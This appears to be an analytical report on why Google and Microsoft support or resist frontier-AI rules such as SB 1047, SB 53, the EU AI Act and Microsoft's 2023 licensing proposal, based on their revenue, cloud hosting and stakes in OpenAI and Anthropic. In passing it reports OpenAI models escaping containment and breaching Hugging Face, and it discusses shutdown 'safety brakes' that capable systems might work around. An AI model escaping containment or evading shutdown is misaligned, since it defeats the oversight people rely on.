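# Google and Microsoft in the debate over frontier AI rules, 2023 to 2026

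## The companies and the kinds of rules in dispute

Google and Microsoft are American technology companies that develop or sell frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Since 2023, legislators in Washington, several American states and the European Union have argued over binding rules for these models, meaning legal duties backed by penalties rather than voluntary promises. Microsoft called for government licensing in 2023. Google opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, in 2024, and in June 2026 it proposed an industry-funded regulator supervised by the federal government. Between these statements, both companies were mostly quiet. By late 2026, both had publicly called for federal rules.

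OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also appear in nearly every round of this debate. They are model-only developers, because almost all their revenue comes from their own AI models and the products they build on them. Google and Microsoft are diversified companies, which earn most of their revenue from other businesses. It is an open question whether that difference gives the two groups different reasons to want or resist rules.

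### Where the money comes from

Google makes most of its money from advertising. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in $402.8 billion in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Advertisers paid $294.7 billion of that, most of it for places in and around search results. Google Cloud, which rents computing power and software to other organisations, brought in $58.7 billion, up from $33.1 billion in 2023.

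Alphabet's accounts do not list Gemini, Google's family of frontier models, separately. Consumers get the most capable versions through Google One, a subscription that Alphabet groups with YouTube TV, app sales and Pixel phones. Businesses buy Gemini through Google Cloud, and Google also uses it in search, which makes its money from advertising. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the accounts how much revenue depends on the models that a frontier rule would cover.

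Microsoft depends more on business customers. It took in $331.8 billion in the year to June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the American securities regulator. Its largest source of revenue was server software and its cloud service, Azure, followed by sales of its office suite, Microsoft 365, to organisations.

| Company and year | Source of revenue | $ billion | Share |
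|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2025 | Advertising | 294.7 | 73% |
| | Google Cloud | 58.7 | 15% |
| | Subscriptions, platforms and devices | 48.0 | 12% |
| | Other | 1.4 | under 1% |
| Microsoft, year to June 2026 | Server products and cloud services | 129.4 | 39% |
| | Microsoft 365 for organisations | 102.0 | 31% |
| | Xbox | 21.8 | 7% |
| | LinkedIn | 19.8 | 6% |
| | Windows and devices | 17.1 | 5% |
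| | Search advertising | 15.2 | 5% |
| | Other | 26.6 | 8% |

Microsoft doesn't report AI revenue separately either. It counts its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, as office software, and the consumer version of Copilot under search advertising. In its earnings release for the quarter to March, Microsoft (2026) estimated that its AI business had an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, more than double the year before. That is about a ninth of the whole company's revenue over the year, though the comparison is rough because a run rate scales a recent period up to a full year.

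Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which summarises the prospectus the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. About 80% of the first-half revenue came from customers who pay by use, according to Grandhi (2026) in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*. They pay by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Subscriptions supply most of the rest. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in the prospectus and no sign of plans for one.

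Model-only companies are no longer necessarily small, however. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the nine months to September was $33.2 billion, which works out to about $17 billion for the third quarter. At that quarterly pace, Anthropic's annual revenue would exceed Google Cloud's 2025 revenue.

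OpenAI has not listed its shares and publishes no comparable accounts, so its figures come from its executives and from press reports. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of the third quarter of 2026, and Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* cites a report that revenue stayed roughly flat from then to the end of November. The company wants more revenue from subscriptions and advertising, since the vast majority of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing. Advertising makes OpenAI slightly more like Google, but the advertisements appear inside a product that runs on OpenAI's own models, so an order that took those models off the market would also remove the advertisements.

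### Four roles in the market

AI laws usually base a company's duties on what it does with a model, and one company can have several roles. Four roles matter here, and Google and Microsoft hold all of them.

A developer is the company that trains a model. Google is clearly a developer because it trains Gemini. Microsoft fits the definition less clearly. It has released its own models, including the small Phi models and, in 2025, MAI-1-preview, but it built its Copilot products chiefly on models from OpenAI, in which it has invested since 2019.

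A cloud host rents out the data centres on which other companies train and run their models. Microsoft told investors that Azure's revenue passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026. Some of the largest customers for this capacity are rival developers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through 2033 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

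A deployer builds a model, its own or someone else's, into a product that people use. Microsoft does this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which has more than 30 million paid seats, according to Outlook Business. Google does it in search and in its subscription products.

A distributor brings customers a model or an AI product that it may or may not have made. Google can do this through Android, Chrome and the Google Play store, and Microsoft through Windows, which PC makers preinstall. Both also resell Anthropic's Claude. Customers buy access through their existing cloud accounts, and the cloud provider bills them, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times.

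OpenAI and Anthropic are mainly developers and deployers. They buy most of their computing power from other companies, and Anthropic also reaches about half its market through others. In its prospectus, Anthropic called the three cloud companies "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah, and Google and Microsoft were among the partners due to buy shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the public offering, according to Observer. Diversified and model-only companies therefore differ in their sources of revenue but are linked by ownership. A rule that raised Anthropic's costs or delayed its products would also affect Google, which is its supplier, reseller and shareholder.

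### The kinds of rule

Several laws and bills cover only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the additions and multiplications that computers perform while a model learns. The requirements for those developers vary widely.

Licensing is the strictest proposal. It would require a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model, much as a drug maker needs approval before selling a medicine.

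A rule on safety frameworks leaves that decision with the developer. The developer must publish a document that lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for, such as help with making biological weapons, and what it does when it finds one. The rule usually penalizes the company for failing to publish or for breaking its own stated commitments.

Independent audits can be procedural or substantive. If a company has promised to test before release whether each new model can help with biological weapons, a procedural audit checks whether the company ran those tests. A substantive audit checks whether the model is safe enough, by a standard that someone other than the company has set. A company with a weak framework can pass a procedural audit, so a statement of support for "independent audits" means little unless it specifies which kind.

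Incident reporting rules require a company to notify a public body of serious failures, normally within a fixed time. Mint describes a recent example of such a failure from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs. Under a negligence standard, the injured party must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it only has to show that the model caused the harm. These rules don't require official approval in advance, but the damages a developer might owe have no obvious upper limit unless the law sets one.

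Know-your-customer rules, an idea from banking, require cloud providers to identify any customer that buys enough computing power to train a frontier model. Google and Microsoft would have to make these checks, and Anthropic, as a cloud customer, would be subject to them.

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. It determines which government's rules apply but does not itself impose duties on anyone. "Floor" preemption leaves stricter state laws in force, while the stronger form overrides them even if the federal law requires less. A company that says "we support federal regulation" may therefore be asking for more rules or for fewer.

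### Where a company's position shows

A signed letter to a legislator or governor is the most informative source on a company's view of a rule, because the company is accountable for the wording and the letter addresses a specific text. Even so, a company can praise a bill's aim in the opening paragraph and later ask for amendments that would remove the bill's penalties.

A registered position is the stance that a legislature's bill analysis records for an organisation: support, oppose, oppose unless amended, or concerns. Entries are easy to compare across companies, but each applies to one version of a bill, and legislators may rewrite the bill a week later. A company without an entry may still have had a position but preferred to talk to legislators in private or let someone else write to them.

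Companies often raise objections to AI rules through a trade association, a body that lobbies for its member companies. The association sends letters under its own name, and its members need not agree with every line. A company can therefore have its objections put to a legislature without signing them, but membership alone doesn't prove that a given company wanted a letter sent.

Executives' speeches and essays are the loosest of the four. They tend to state principles, often before there is a bill to apply them to, and the speaker may not be speaking for the company. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on his personal blog in September 2026 that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Two months later, as Observer notes, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.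 The two are consistent if he wants a slowdown that binds every developer and expects to keep competing until there is one, but someone who read only the essay or only the filing would misunderstand the company.

Microsoft warned investors in its annual report that legal requirements can be "unclear and vary significantly across jurisdictions". This is a disclosure of business risk that covers privacy, telecommunications and many other areas, so it is hard to read as a position on AI bills, although it is consistent with a preference for one national law.

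Much of the apparent inconsistency in the companies' record comes from differences in audience, date and authorship. A company president who calls for federal law in a speech and a lobbyist who opposes a state bill may be carrying out the same policy.

### Two rival claims

One claim is that a diversified company has more to lose from rules and less to gain. A frontier rule could affect its search engine, office software or cloud customers as well as its models, while any trust in AI that the rule created would increase only part of its revenue. If this is right, Google and Microsoft would oppose rules that OpenAI and Anthropic accept, most strongly when those rules impose duties on companies that host, deploy or distribute models.

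The opposing claim is that large companies can comply with rules cheaply and therefore favour them. Microsoft lists 14,000 people in general and administrative jobs in its annual report, while Anthropic has about 5,300 employees in all, according to Rijo. Microsoft also already runs independent compliance functions for two European laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. A safety framework or an audit costs Microsoft very little relative to its revenue, but may cost a small competitor a good deal. If this is right, Google and Microsoft should favour rules with a fixed cost and oppose only open-ended liability and licences that could block a product.

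The two claims are compatible, since a company could welcome audits and fight a know-your-customer duty. But neither claim alone easily explains why Google and Microsoft would disagree about the same rule, because both companies are huge and diversified. Where they did disagree, there must have been another reason, perhaps that Google depends on advertisers and Microsoft on business customers. The size argument is also weaker by late 2026. Anthropic, which takes in $17 billion in a quarter, can afford an audit too, so if companies favor rules because they can easily afford to comply, Anthropic should by now favor them nearly as much as Microsoft does.

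## How a frontier rule affects a company with other businesses

A company that can easily pay for an audit may still dislike the rule that requires it, because the rule might also expose the company to a large fine, oblige its cloud business to check on customers, or lower the value of its shares in a competitor. Seven such effects matter for Google and Microsoft. Some give them a reason to want a rule, others a reason to fight it, and a few affect the two companies quite differently.

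### Fixed compliance costs

The State of California's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier-model law enacted in September 2025, is a good example of what compliance involves. It requires a large developer to publish a safety framework covering ten topics, review it every year, and publish its reasons within 30 days of any material change. With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and run an anonymous channel for employees to raise warnings.

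This work depends on how many models a company releases and how many incidents it has, and almost none of it grows with sales. If it all cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, that would be 0.002% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025 and 0.003% of Microsoft's in its latest financial year. For Anthropic, it would have been 2.6% of revenue in 2024 and 0.2% in 2025, and it would be about 0.015% at its revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026.

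Economists have long suspected that established companies favor rules that work this way. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. He thought they wanted the state to control the entry of new competitors, among other things, and to hold back substitutes for their products or promote complements to them. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued more specifically in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own cost per unit, provided that the market price rises by more.

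In an example with invented numbers, two companies each charge $10 for the same amount of model use, which costs the larger company $8 to supply and the smaller one $9. A new rule requires human review of risky requests, which adds 10 cents to the larger company's cost and $2 to the smaller company's. The smaller company now loses money at any price below $11, so the larger one can charge nearly $11 and increase its margin from $2 to about $2.90, even though its costs went up.

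The example works because the cost applies to every sale. Publishing a framework doesn't add to the cost of answering each request, so it gives the smaller company no reason to raise its price. A fixed cost helps the larger company only if it drives a competitor out or stops one from starting. SB 53 makes that unlikely, because most of its duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but their public reports need only basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A developer with Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million would have had the lighter duties.

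Licensing fits Stigler's theory better, since a regulator that can refuse permission controls entry directly. But his point about complements is a reason to doubt that Google and Microsoft would want licensing. Both companies sell computing power, which is a complement to AI models. If licences left three frontier developers instead of ten, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses would lose customers and have fewer outside models to resell. A developer that sells only models would not have these losses, so it would keep more of the benefit of a closed market.

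Fixed costs therefore give all four large companies a weak reason to accept frameworks and procedural audits.

### Fines and lawsuits

Penalties differ much more between the companies, because legislators have used three different formulas. One bases the fine on the cost of the model, another sets a fixed cap, and the third bases the fine on the whole company's revenue.

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), which never became law, would have let the state's attorney general seek up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30% for a later one. The fines would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The calculation used average market prices for cloud computing, so Google would have had no discount for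 training on its own chips. In an earlier version from March, the percentages applied to the whole cost of developing the model, excluding labour, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

SB 53 caps penalties at a fixed $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a false statement about its risks or breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Legislators first set the maximum at $10 million and later cut it by amendment, according to a California Legislature bill analysis.

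Under Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it finds that they broke the rules intentionally or negligently. In *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, the law firm Freshfields interprets the Act's fines as applying to the turnover of the whole group. For Google, that would mean Alphabet's turnover, including search advertising and YouTube.

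This comparison assumes that each company developed the same model, using $200 million of computing power to train it, and broke the rule. It uses 2025 revenue for Alphabet ($402.8 billion) and Anthropic ($4.59 billion), and revenue for the year to June 2026 for Microsoft ($331.8 billion). Microsoft's AI revenue is the $37 billion annual run rate it estimated in the spring.

| Rule | Company | Maximum fine | Share of total revenue | Share of AI revenue |
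|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation | Alphabet | $20 million | 0.005% | not published |
| | Microsoft | $20 million | 0.006% | 0.05% |
| | Anthropic | $20 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| SB 1047, later violation | Alphabet | $60 million | 0.015% | not published |
| | Microsoft | $60 million | 0.018% | 0.16% |
| | Anthropic | $60 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| SB 53, each violation | Alphabet | $1 million | 0.0002% | not published |
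| | Microsoft | $1 million | 0.0003% | 0.003% |
| | Anthropic | $1 million | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Alphabet | $12.1 billion | 3% | not published |
| | Microsoft | $10.0 billion | 3% | 27% |
| | Anthropic | $138 million | 3% | 3% |

Alphabet earns enough in about 80 seconds to pay the maximum fine under SB 53. Its maximum fine under the EU rule is 60 times what the model cost to train and 88 times what Anthropic would owe for the same breach.

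The European formula sets the maximum fine at 3% of total revenue for every company, which is a larger share of AI revenue for companies with other businesses. If a company gets a fraction *s* of its revenue from AI, the maximum fine as a share of its AI revenue is 3% divided by *s*. Anthropic's *s* is 1, so its maximum is 3%. Microsoft's is about 0.11, so its maximum is about 27%. The gap shrinks as AI becomes a larger part of Microsoft's business.

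The maximum fine a company faces could change what it decides to sell. Suppose a new AI feature would earn $100 million in Europe, with a 1% chance of the maximum fine. The expected fine is about $121 million for Alphabet and $1.4 million for Anthropic, so Alphabet should keep the feature out of Europe and Anthropic should launch it, although the feature and the chance of a fine are the same. The example exaggerates the effect, since the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of a breach and keep the fine proportionate, and a company can challenge it in court. Even so, it shows why a diversified company would care a lot about the wording of a penalty clause.

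The $10 billion maximum is relevant to models that Microsoft develops itself, since OpenAI is normally the provider for Microsoft products that run on OpenAI's models. Anthropic's low maximum will soon rise. If its revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion and its maximum fine in 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

Lawsuits for damages work the other way, because damages depend on the harm and not on the size of the defendant. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages as well as fines, and one of the disasters it covered was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. A $500 million judgment would equal 0.1% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue and 11% of Anthropic's. A court order to withdraw a model would be even worse for a company that only develops models, whereas Google would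 still have its search engine, which was very profitable before Gemini existed.

An old counterargument, which economists call the judgment-proof problem, is that a company can't lose more than it has. A start-up facing a $10 billion claim would go bankrupt and leave most of the claim unpaid, while Alphabet would have to pay in full, so plaintiffs have more reason to pursue Alphabet. SB 1047 would also have allowed a court to make affiliated companies share liability if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid it and the structure would have blocked recovery. But the counterargument is now much weaker for the leading model-only developers. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has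 pared gains since* (2026).

People can also sue AI developers without a frontier law. A coalition of advocacy groups has already sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). A law that defines reasonable care should therefore have some appeal to developers of every kind, if following it would help them in court.

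### Duties on cloud hosts

SB 1047 would also have given Google and Microsoft duties as cloud hosts. It would have applied to any operator of a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that minimum size would take about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the 10^26-operation threshold, and longer in practice.

When a customer used enough computing power to train a frontier model, the operator would have had to record who the customer was, how it paid and what it planned to use the computers for. The operator would also have had to judge whether the customer intended to train such a model, repeat the check each time, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's models promptly. Because these rules depended only on the amount of computing power used, a company that used a large cluster just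 to run a chatbot or simulate the weather could have come under the same checks.

Hosts faced fines of up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one, and $10 million in total for related violations, which were trivial compared with Azure's revenue. A cloud provider would more likely object on commercial grounds. Customers put their most valuable systems in its data centres on the understanding that it won't look inside them or switch them off, and this duty would weaken both assurances. Google would also have been in the awkward position of having to ask Anthropic about its training plans while developing Gemini to compete with Claude.

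The March 2024 draft of SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to publish uniform prices and refrain from unlawful discrimination in price or access, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Published prices would have been hard to reconcile with cloud providers' practice of negotiating their largest contracts privately. The same duty would have applied to developers that sold access to their models, so Google would have had to publish two price lists and OpenAI one. The final text had no such provision.

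A know-your-customer duty would put most of the paperwork on the companies that rent out chips, not on those that only develop models. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to answer questions from companies that compete with them, which is a real drawback, but they might also benefit if the checks made it harder for foreign competitors to rent chips unnoticed. This mechanism should split the two groups more clearly than any other, because Google and Microsoft have a reason to oppose host duties that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly lack.

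### Burdens on business customers

A rule can also make a company's customers reluctant to buy. Under SB 1047, a copy of a frontier model combined with other software still counted as a derivative of that model, and the developer had to take reasonable care over what derivatives might do. The bill also voided contract terms that shifted the developer's liability to customers in exchange for access. That clause would have favored a bank that built a service on Gemini over Google, because Google couldn't have used its standard contract to pass the risk to the bank.

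The bill could also have given customers duties of their own. A company that adapted a frontier model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have counted as a developer. Few customers would have done this, but more might have worried that they would, and sales teams would have had to address that worry.

Microsoft depends mainly on organisations that buy its software and cloud services, while Google depends mainly on advertisers, who don't need to build anything on Gemini to buy a place in search results. Rules for companies that deploy AI, or uncertainty about those rules, should therefore bother Microsoft more. Microsoft's dependence on these organisations also gives it a reason to want some rule, since a hospital's lawyers, for example, may approve a purchase more readily if the law defines what a responsible supplier does.

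Developers that sell only models face this pressure too. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year, and its five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If a new duty persuades a large bank to stop using AI, Microsoft loses the Copilot subscriptions but keeps the email and spreadsheets, while Anthropic loses the whole account. On this point, a developer that sells mainly to businesses would probably behave much like Microsoft and differently from Google.

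### Shares in rivals and contracts with them

Google owns 13.7% of Anthropic, one of its main competitors, after Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. The shares carry no votes, and Google's stake cannot exceed 14.99%, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Google first invested $2 billion in 2023. It later invested another $10 billion and promised up to $30 billion more, and supplied part of that by buying $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

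Asianet Newsable calculates that each dollar on Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.8 billion to Google, so the stake was worth about $200 billion at the opening price of $111.50. If a new rule cut Anthropic's value by a tenth from that level, Google would lose about $20 billion on paper, more than the maximum fine it faces under the EU's AI Act.

Google owns part of Anthropic and sells it cloud capacity, which complicates the theory that companies gain from rules that raise their rivals' costs. Suppose a rule costs Anthropic's shareholders $1 billion and leaves Google's own costs unchanged. Google loses $137 million through its shares. It gains overall only if the profit from customers who switch from Claude to Gemini exceeds that loss plus whatever Google Cloud loses because Anthropic needs less capacity. The cloud loss may be small for some years, because Anthropic owes Google much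 of its committed spending whether or not it uses the capacity.

Microsoft's main tie is to OpenAI. Under terms the two companies announced in October 2025, Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake they valued at about $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Any shares OpenAI has sold since would have reduced that percentage. If Microsoft still held 27%, a rule that cost OpenAI's shareholders $1 billion would cost Microsoft $270 million, about twice Google's loss in the equivalent case. Microsoft also depends on OpenAI's models for many of its products, whereas Google has its own Gemini models.

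Microsoft has a smaller interest in Anthropic. Google and Nvidia each took $10 billion of the $26 billion private sale of non-voting shares, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). That leaves at most $6 billion for Microsoft and four others.

None of these holdings gives Google or Microsoft control over how a model-only developer lobbies. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust elects four of its seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. An Anthropic letter supporting a bill should therefore not be attributed to Google.

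Minority ownership also has a legal advantage. Under SB 53, a company is a developer's affiliate only if one controls the other or the same owner controls both. Google's non-voting stake in Anthropic doesn't meet that test, so Google can earn money from Claude as a shareholder, cloud host and reseller while Anthropic alone carries the developer's duties. A diversified company therefore has a reason to prefer rules on developers over rules on hosts and distributors, even though it is also a developer.

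### A reputation for safety

Anthropic makes safety part of its pitch to investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of the people it affects. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

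A company that markets itself as careful can gain from regulation in two ways. If it already pays for careful testing, a law that makes competitors pay too removes their cost advantage. An outside audit also lets it prove a claim that customers otherwise have to take on trust. But if every developer passes the same audit, customers have less reason to choose the one that was careful first. A company with a strong reputation should therefore want rules close to its existing practice, with room to exceed them.

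Some readers doubt that Anthropic's commitment goes that far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI safety, thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also reads it as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that most of the company's proposals for pacing development depend on the whole industry taking part. A company with no other business to live on while its competitors race ahead has a stronger wish for a slowdown that binds everyone.

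Google and Microsoft have less to gain from a good record on model safety than a company that sells only AI. It might help sell Gemini or Copilot, but it would do little for search advertising or Xbox. A bad accident, however, could hurt their other businesses. If a Gemini model broke into another company's computers, Google Cloud's customers would ask whether their own data was safe. A diversified company therefore has a reason to be careful in private, but not much reason to campaign in public.

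Taking a public position on safety can also cost a company money. Moran notes that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use. Microsoft and Google also sell cloud services and office software to governments, so a similar dispute would endanger contracts unrelated to frontier models. One would expect them to leave public argument to trade associations more often than Anthropic does.

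### Existing antitrust cases

Google already had a serious antitrust problem when this debate began. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, and in September 2025 he barred it from exclusive contracts for distributing search, its Chrome browser, its voice assistant and the Gemini app. The Justice Department had asked him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but in March 2025 it dropped that request and asked for advance notice of new investments instead. Microsoft had faced its own monopoly case a generation earlier, and in late 2024 the press reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which also enforces antitrust law, had opened a broad investigation of it.

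American courts generally protect lobbying, so a company can ask for a law that would hurt its competitors without breaking antitrust law. The danger is that the request will look bad. If Google called for licences, opponents would say that a convicted monopolist wanted the government to choose its competitors, and they could repeat the charge to the judges and officials who supervise Google's conduct. In 2023, OpenAI could make the same proposal with far less to lose, as could Microsoft, whose monopoly case was two decades old.

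If the leading developers agreed among themselves to delay their next models, a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restriction on supply, even if its purpose was safety. To address this problem, the March 2024 version of SB 1047 would have had a state agency set up confidential forums where developers could share safety practices in a way consistent with antitrust law. A company already under court supervision has a particular interest in such arrangements, because joining a process run by the government is much less risky than organising one with competitors.

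Antitrust law may also affect the form of Google's investments. In 2024 Britain's competition authority concluded that Google's partnership with Anthropic didn't qualify for a merger investigation. An investor that wanted to keep it that way would probably choose terms like Google's, which are non-voting shares and a stake capped just under 15%, though it might also accept them for other reasons. Large developers that only make models also face antitrust risk, particularly if they want an industry-wide slowdown, but they have no judgment against them comparable to the one against Google and have more freedom to propose rules that would limit competition.

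### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms overlap, so it is easy to find one that fits any position after the fact. Support for a published safety framework, for example, is almost no evidence of a company's motive, since low compliance costs, a valuable reputation and a stake in a rival could each lead to it. Objections are better evidence, because a company that accepts a bill's testing duties but fights its penalty clause or its duties on cloud hosts shows which of its businesses it wants to protect. The clearest tests are the cases where the predictions in the table differ between Google and Microsoft, or between the diversified companies and the model-only developers.

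| Mechanism | Google and Microsoft | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance costs | Accept frameworks and procedural audits | Resist while small, accept once revenue is in the billions |
| Fines and lawsuits | Fight fines on worldwide revenue most; tolerate fixed caps | Fight open-ended damages and orders to withdraw a model most |
| Duties on cloud hosts | Oppose | Stay neutral or object mildly |
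| Burdens on business customers | Microsoft objects more than Google, and wants clarity more | Object about as much as Microsoft |
| Shares in rivals and contracts with them | Prefer duties on developers to duties on hosts and resellers; avoid rules that hurt their partners | No equivalent holdings |
| A reputation for safety | Support rules quietly, if at all | Campaign publicly for rules close to existing practice |
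| Existing antitrust cases | Google avoids asking for licences and prefers government-supervised cooperation; Microsoft is freer | Free to propose licences or a coordinated slowdown |

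## 2023: Microsoft asks for licences, Google for existing agencies

On 25 May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a policy paper by Brad Smith, its vice chair and president. Smith called for a new federal agency, licences for the most capable models, and licences for the data centres that train and run them. Microsoft had reason to oppose the data centre licences, since it rents out data centres itself. Google had published its own policy paper on 19 May and did not ask for a new agency.

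Smith was backing a request that OpenAI had already made. On 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for a new agency to license the most powerful AI projects, with the power to revoke licences and enforce safety standards (Wheeler, 2023). Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and cloud host, so the Blueprint was partly a show of support for a partner. It was also a fairly detailed proposal, and much of the detail concerned Microsoft's own business.

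### Three layers of rules

Smith divided AI technology into layers and proposed different rules for three of them. The top layer is the applications people use, such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Bing Chat. For these, he mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. Laws against racial discrimination in mortgage lending, for example, still apply when a bank uses AI, so the bank's regulator needs staff who understand AI more than it needs a new law.

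For the most capable models, the second layer, Smith thought existing law was not enough. Developers couldn't fully predict what these models would be able to do, and had sometimes found out only by releasing them to a limited group of users. He proposed that a developer should need a licence to train and deploy such a model. To get one, it might have to notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, let internal and external experts test it before release, and pass several checkpoints along the way. After release it would have to keep monitoring the model. At the paper's launch Smith said that the agency should learn about the testing before a company deployed a model, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*

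Smith suggested that governments start by using the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models needed a licence, although he expected that measure to become outdated quickly. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given ability, a fixed threshold will miss some models that are as capable as those it previously covered. He wanted governments to replace the threshold soon with a test of what a model can do, and offered Microsoft's help in writing one. He gave no figure for the first threshold.

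The third layer is the data centre. A trained model is a file, and Smith pointed out that it is easy to move across a border. A building full of specialised chips is much harder to hide, so he proposed licensing data centre operators too. They would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly show that they complied with export controls.

Smith connected the layers by extending banking's know-your-customer rule to cover cloud, customers and content, which he called KY3C. Developers of powerful models would have to know their cloud, which in practice meant using only licensed data centres. Whichever company dealt directly with a customer would have to know that customer, at least for sensitive uses. Labels should also let the public recognise video and other material made by AI.

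A separate proposal dealt with AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. Smith wanted the government to define which systems counted, leaving out low-risk tools such as a power company's customer service software. Developers would have to build in a "safety brake", a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Operators would have to test the brake regularly and run the system only in a licensed data centre, where the host could step in if the brake failed.

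Smith himself raised the objection that a sufficiently capable system might work around its brakes. He answered that the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for this kind of ability and concluded that they weren't capable enough. That was reassuring about the models of early 2023, but for later models he could offer only more testing and the licences.

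### What would have bound Microsoft

In 2023 OpenAI trained its models on computers that Microsoft ran. Microsoft had built a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 graphics chips. GPT-4 ran on Azure, and Microsoft sold access to it through its Azure OpenAI Service. The licence for models would therefore have applied mainly to OpenAI, and the duties on data centres to Microsoft.

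| Proposed duty | Who would carry it | Effect on Microsoft in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to train and deploy a highly capable model | Developer | Mainly indirect, through OpenAI |
| Licence to operate an AI data centre | Cloud host | Direct, including the Iowa site |
| Know the cloud | Developer | OpenAI would need Azure to hold a licence |
| Know the customer, for sensitive uses | Whoever deals with the customer | Direct, for buyers of the Azure OpenAI Service |
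| Report computing use that looks like a large training run | Cloud host | Direct |
| Exchange information about security threats | Cloud host, developer and regulator | Direct |
| Second safety brake for critical infrastructure | Cloud host | Direct, if Azure hosted such a system |
| Label AI-made content | Whoever offers the product | Direct, for products such as Bing Chat |

These duties resemble those that SB 1047 would later have put on cloud hosts. Smith's proposal was stricter in one respect, because a regulator can refuse a licence. It counts against the simple prediction that diversified companies will always fight duties on hosts.

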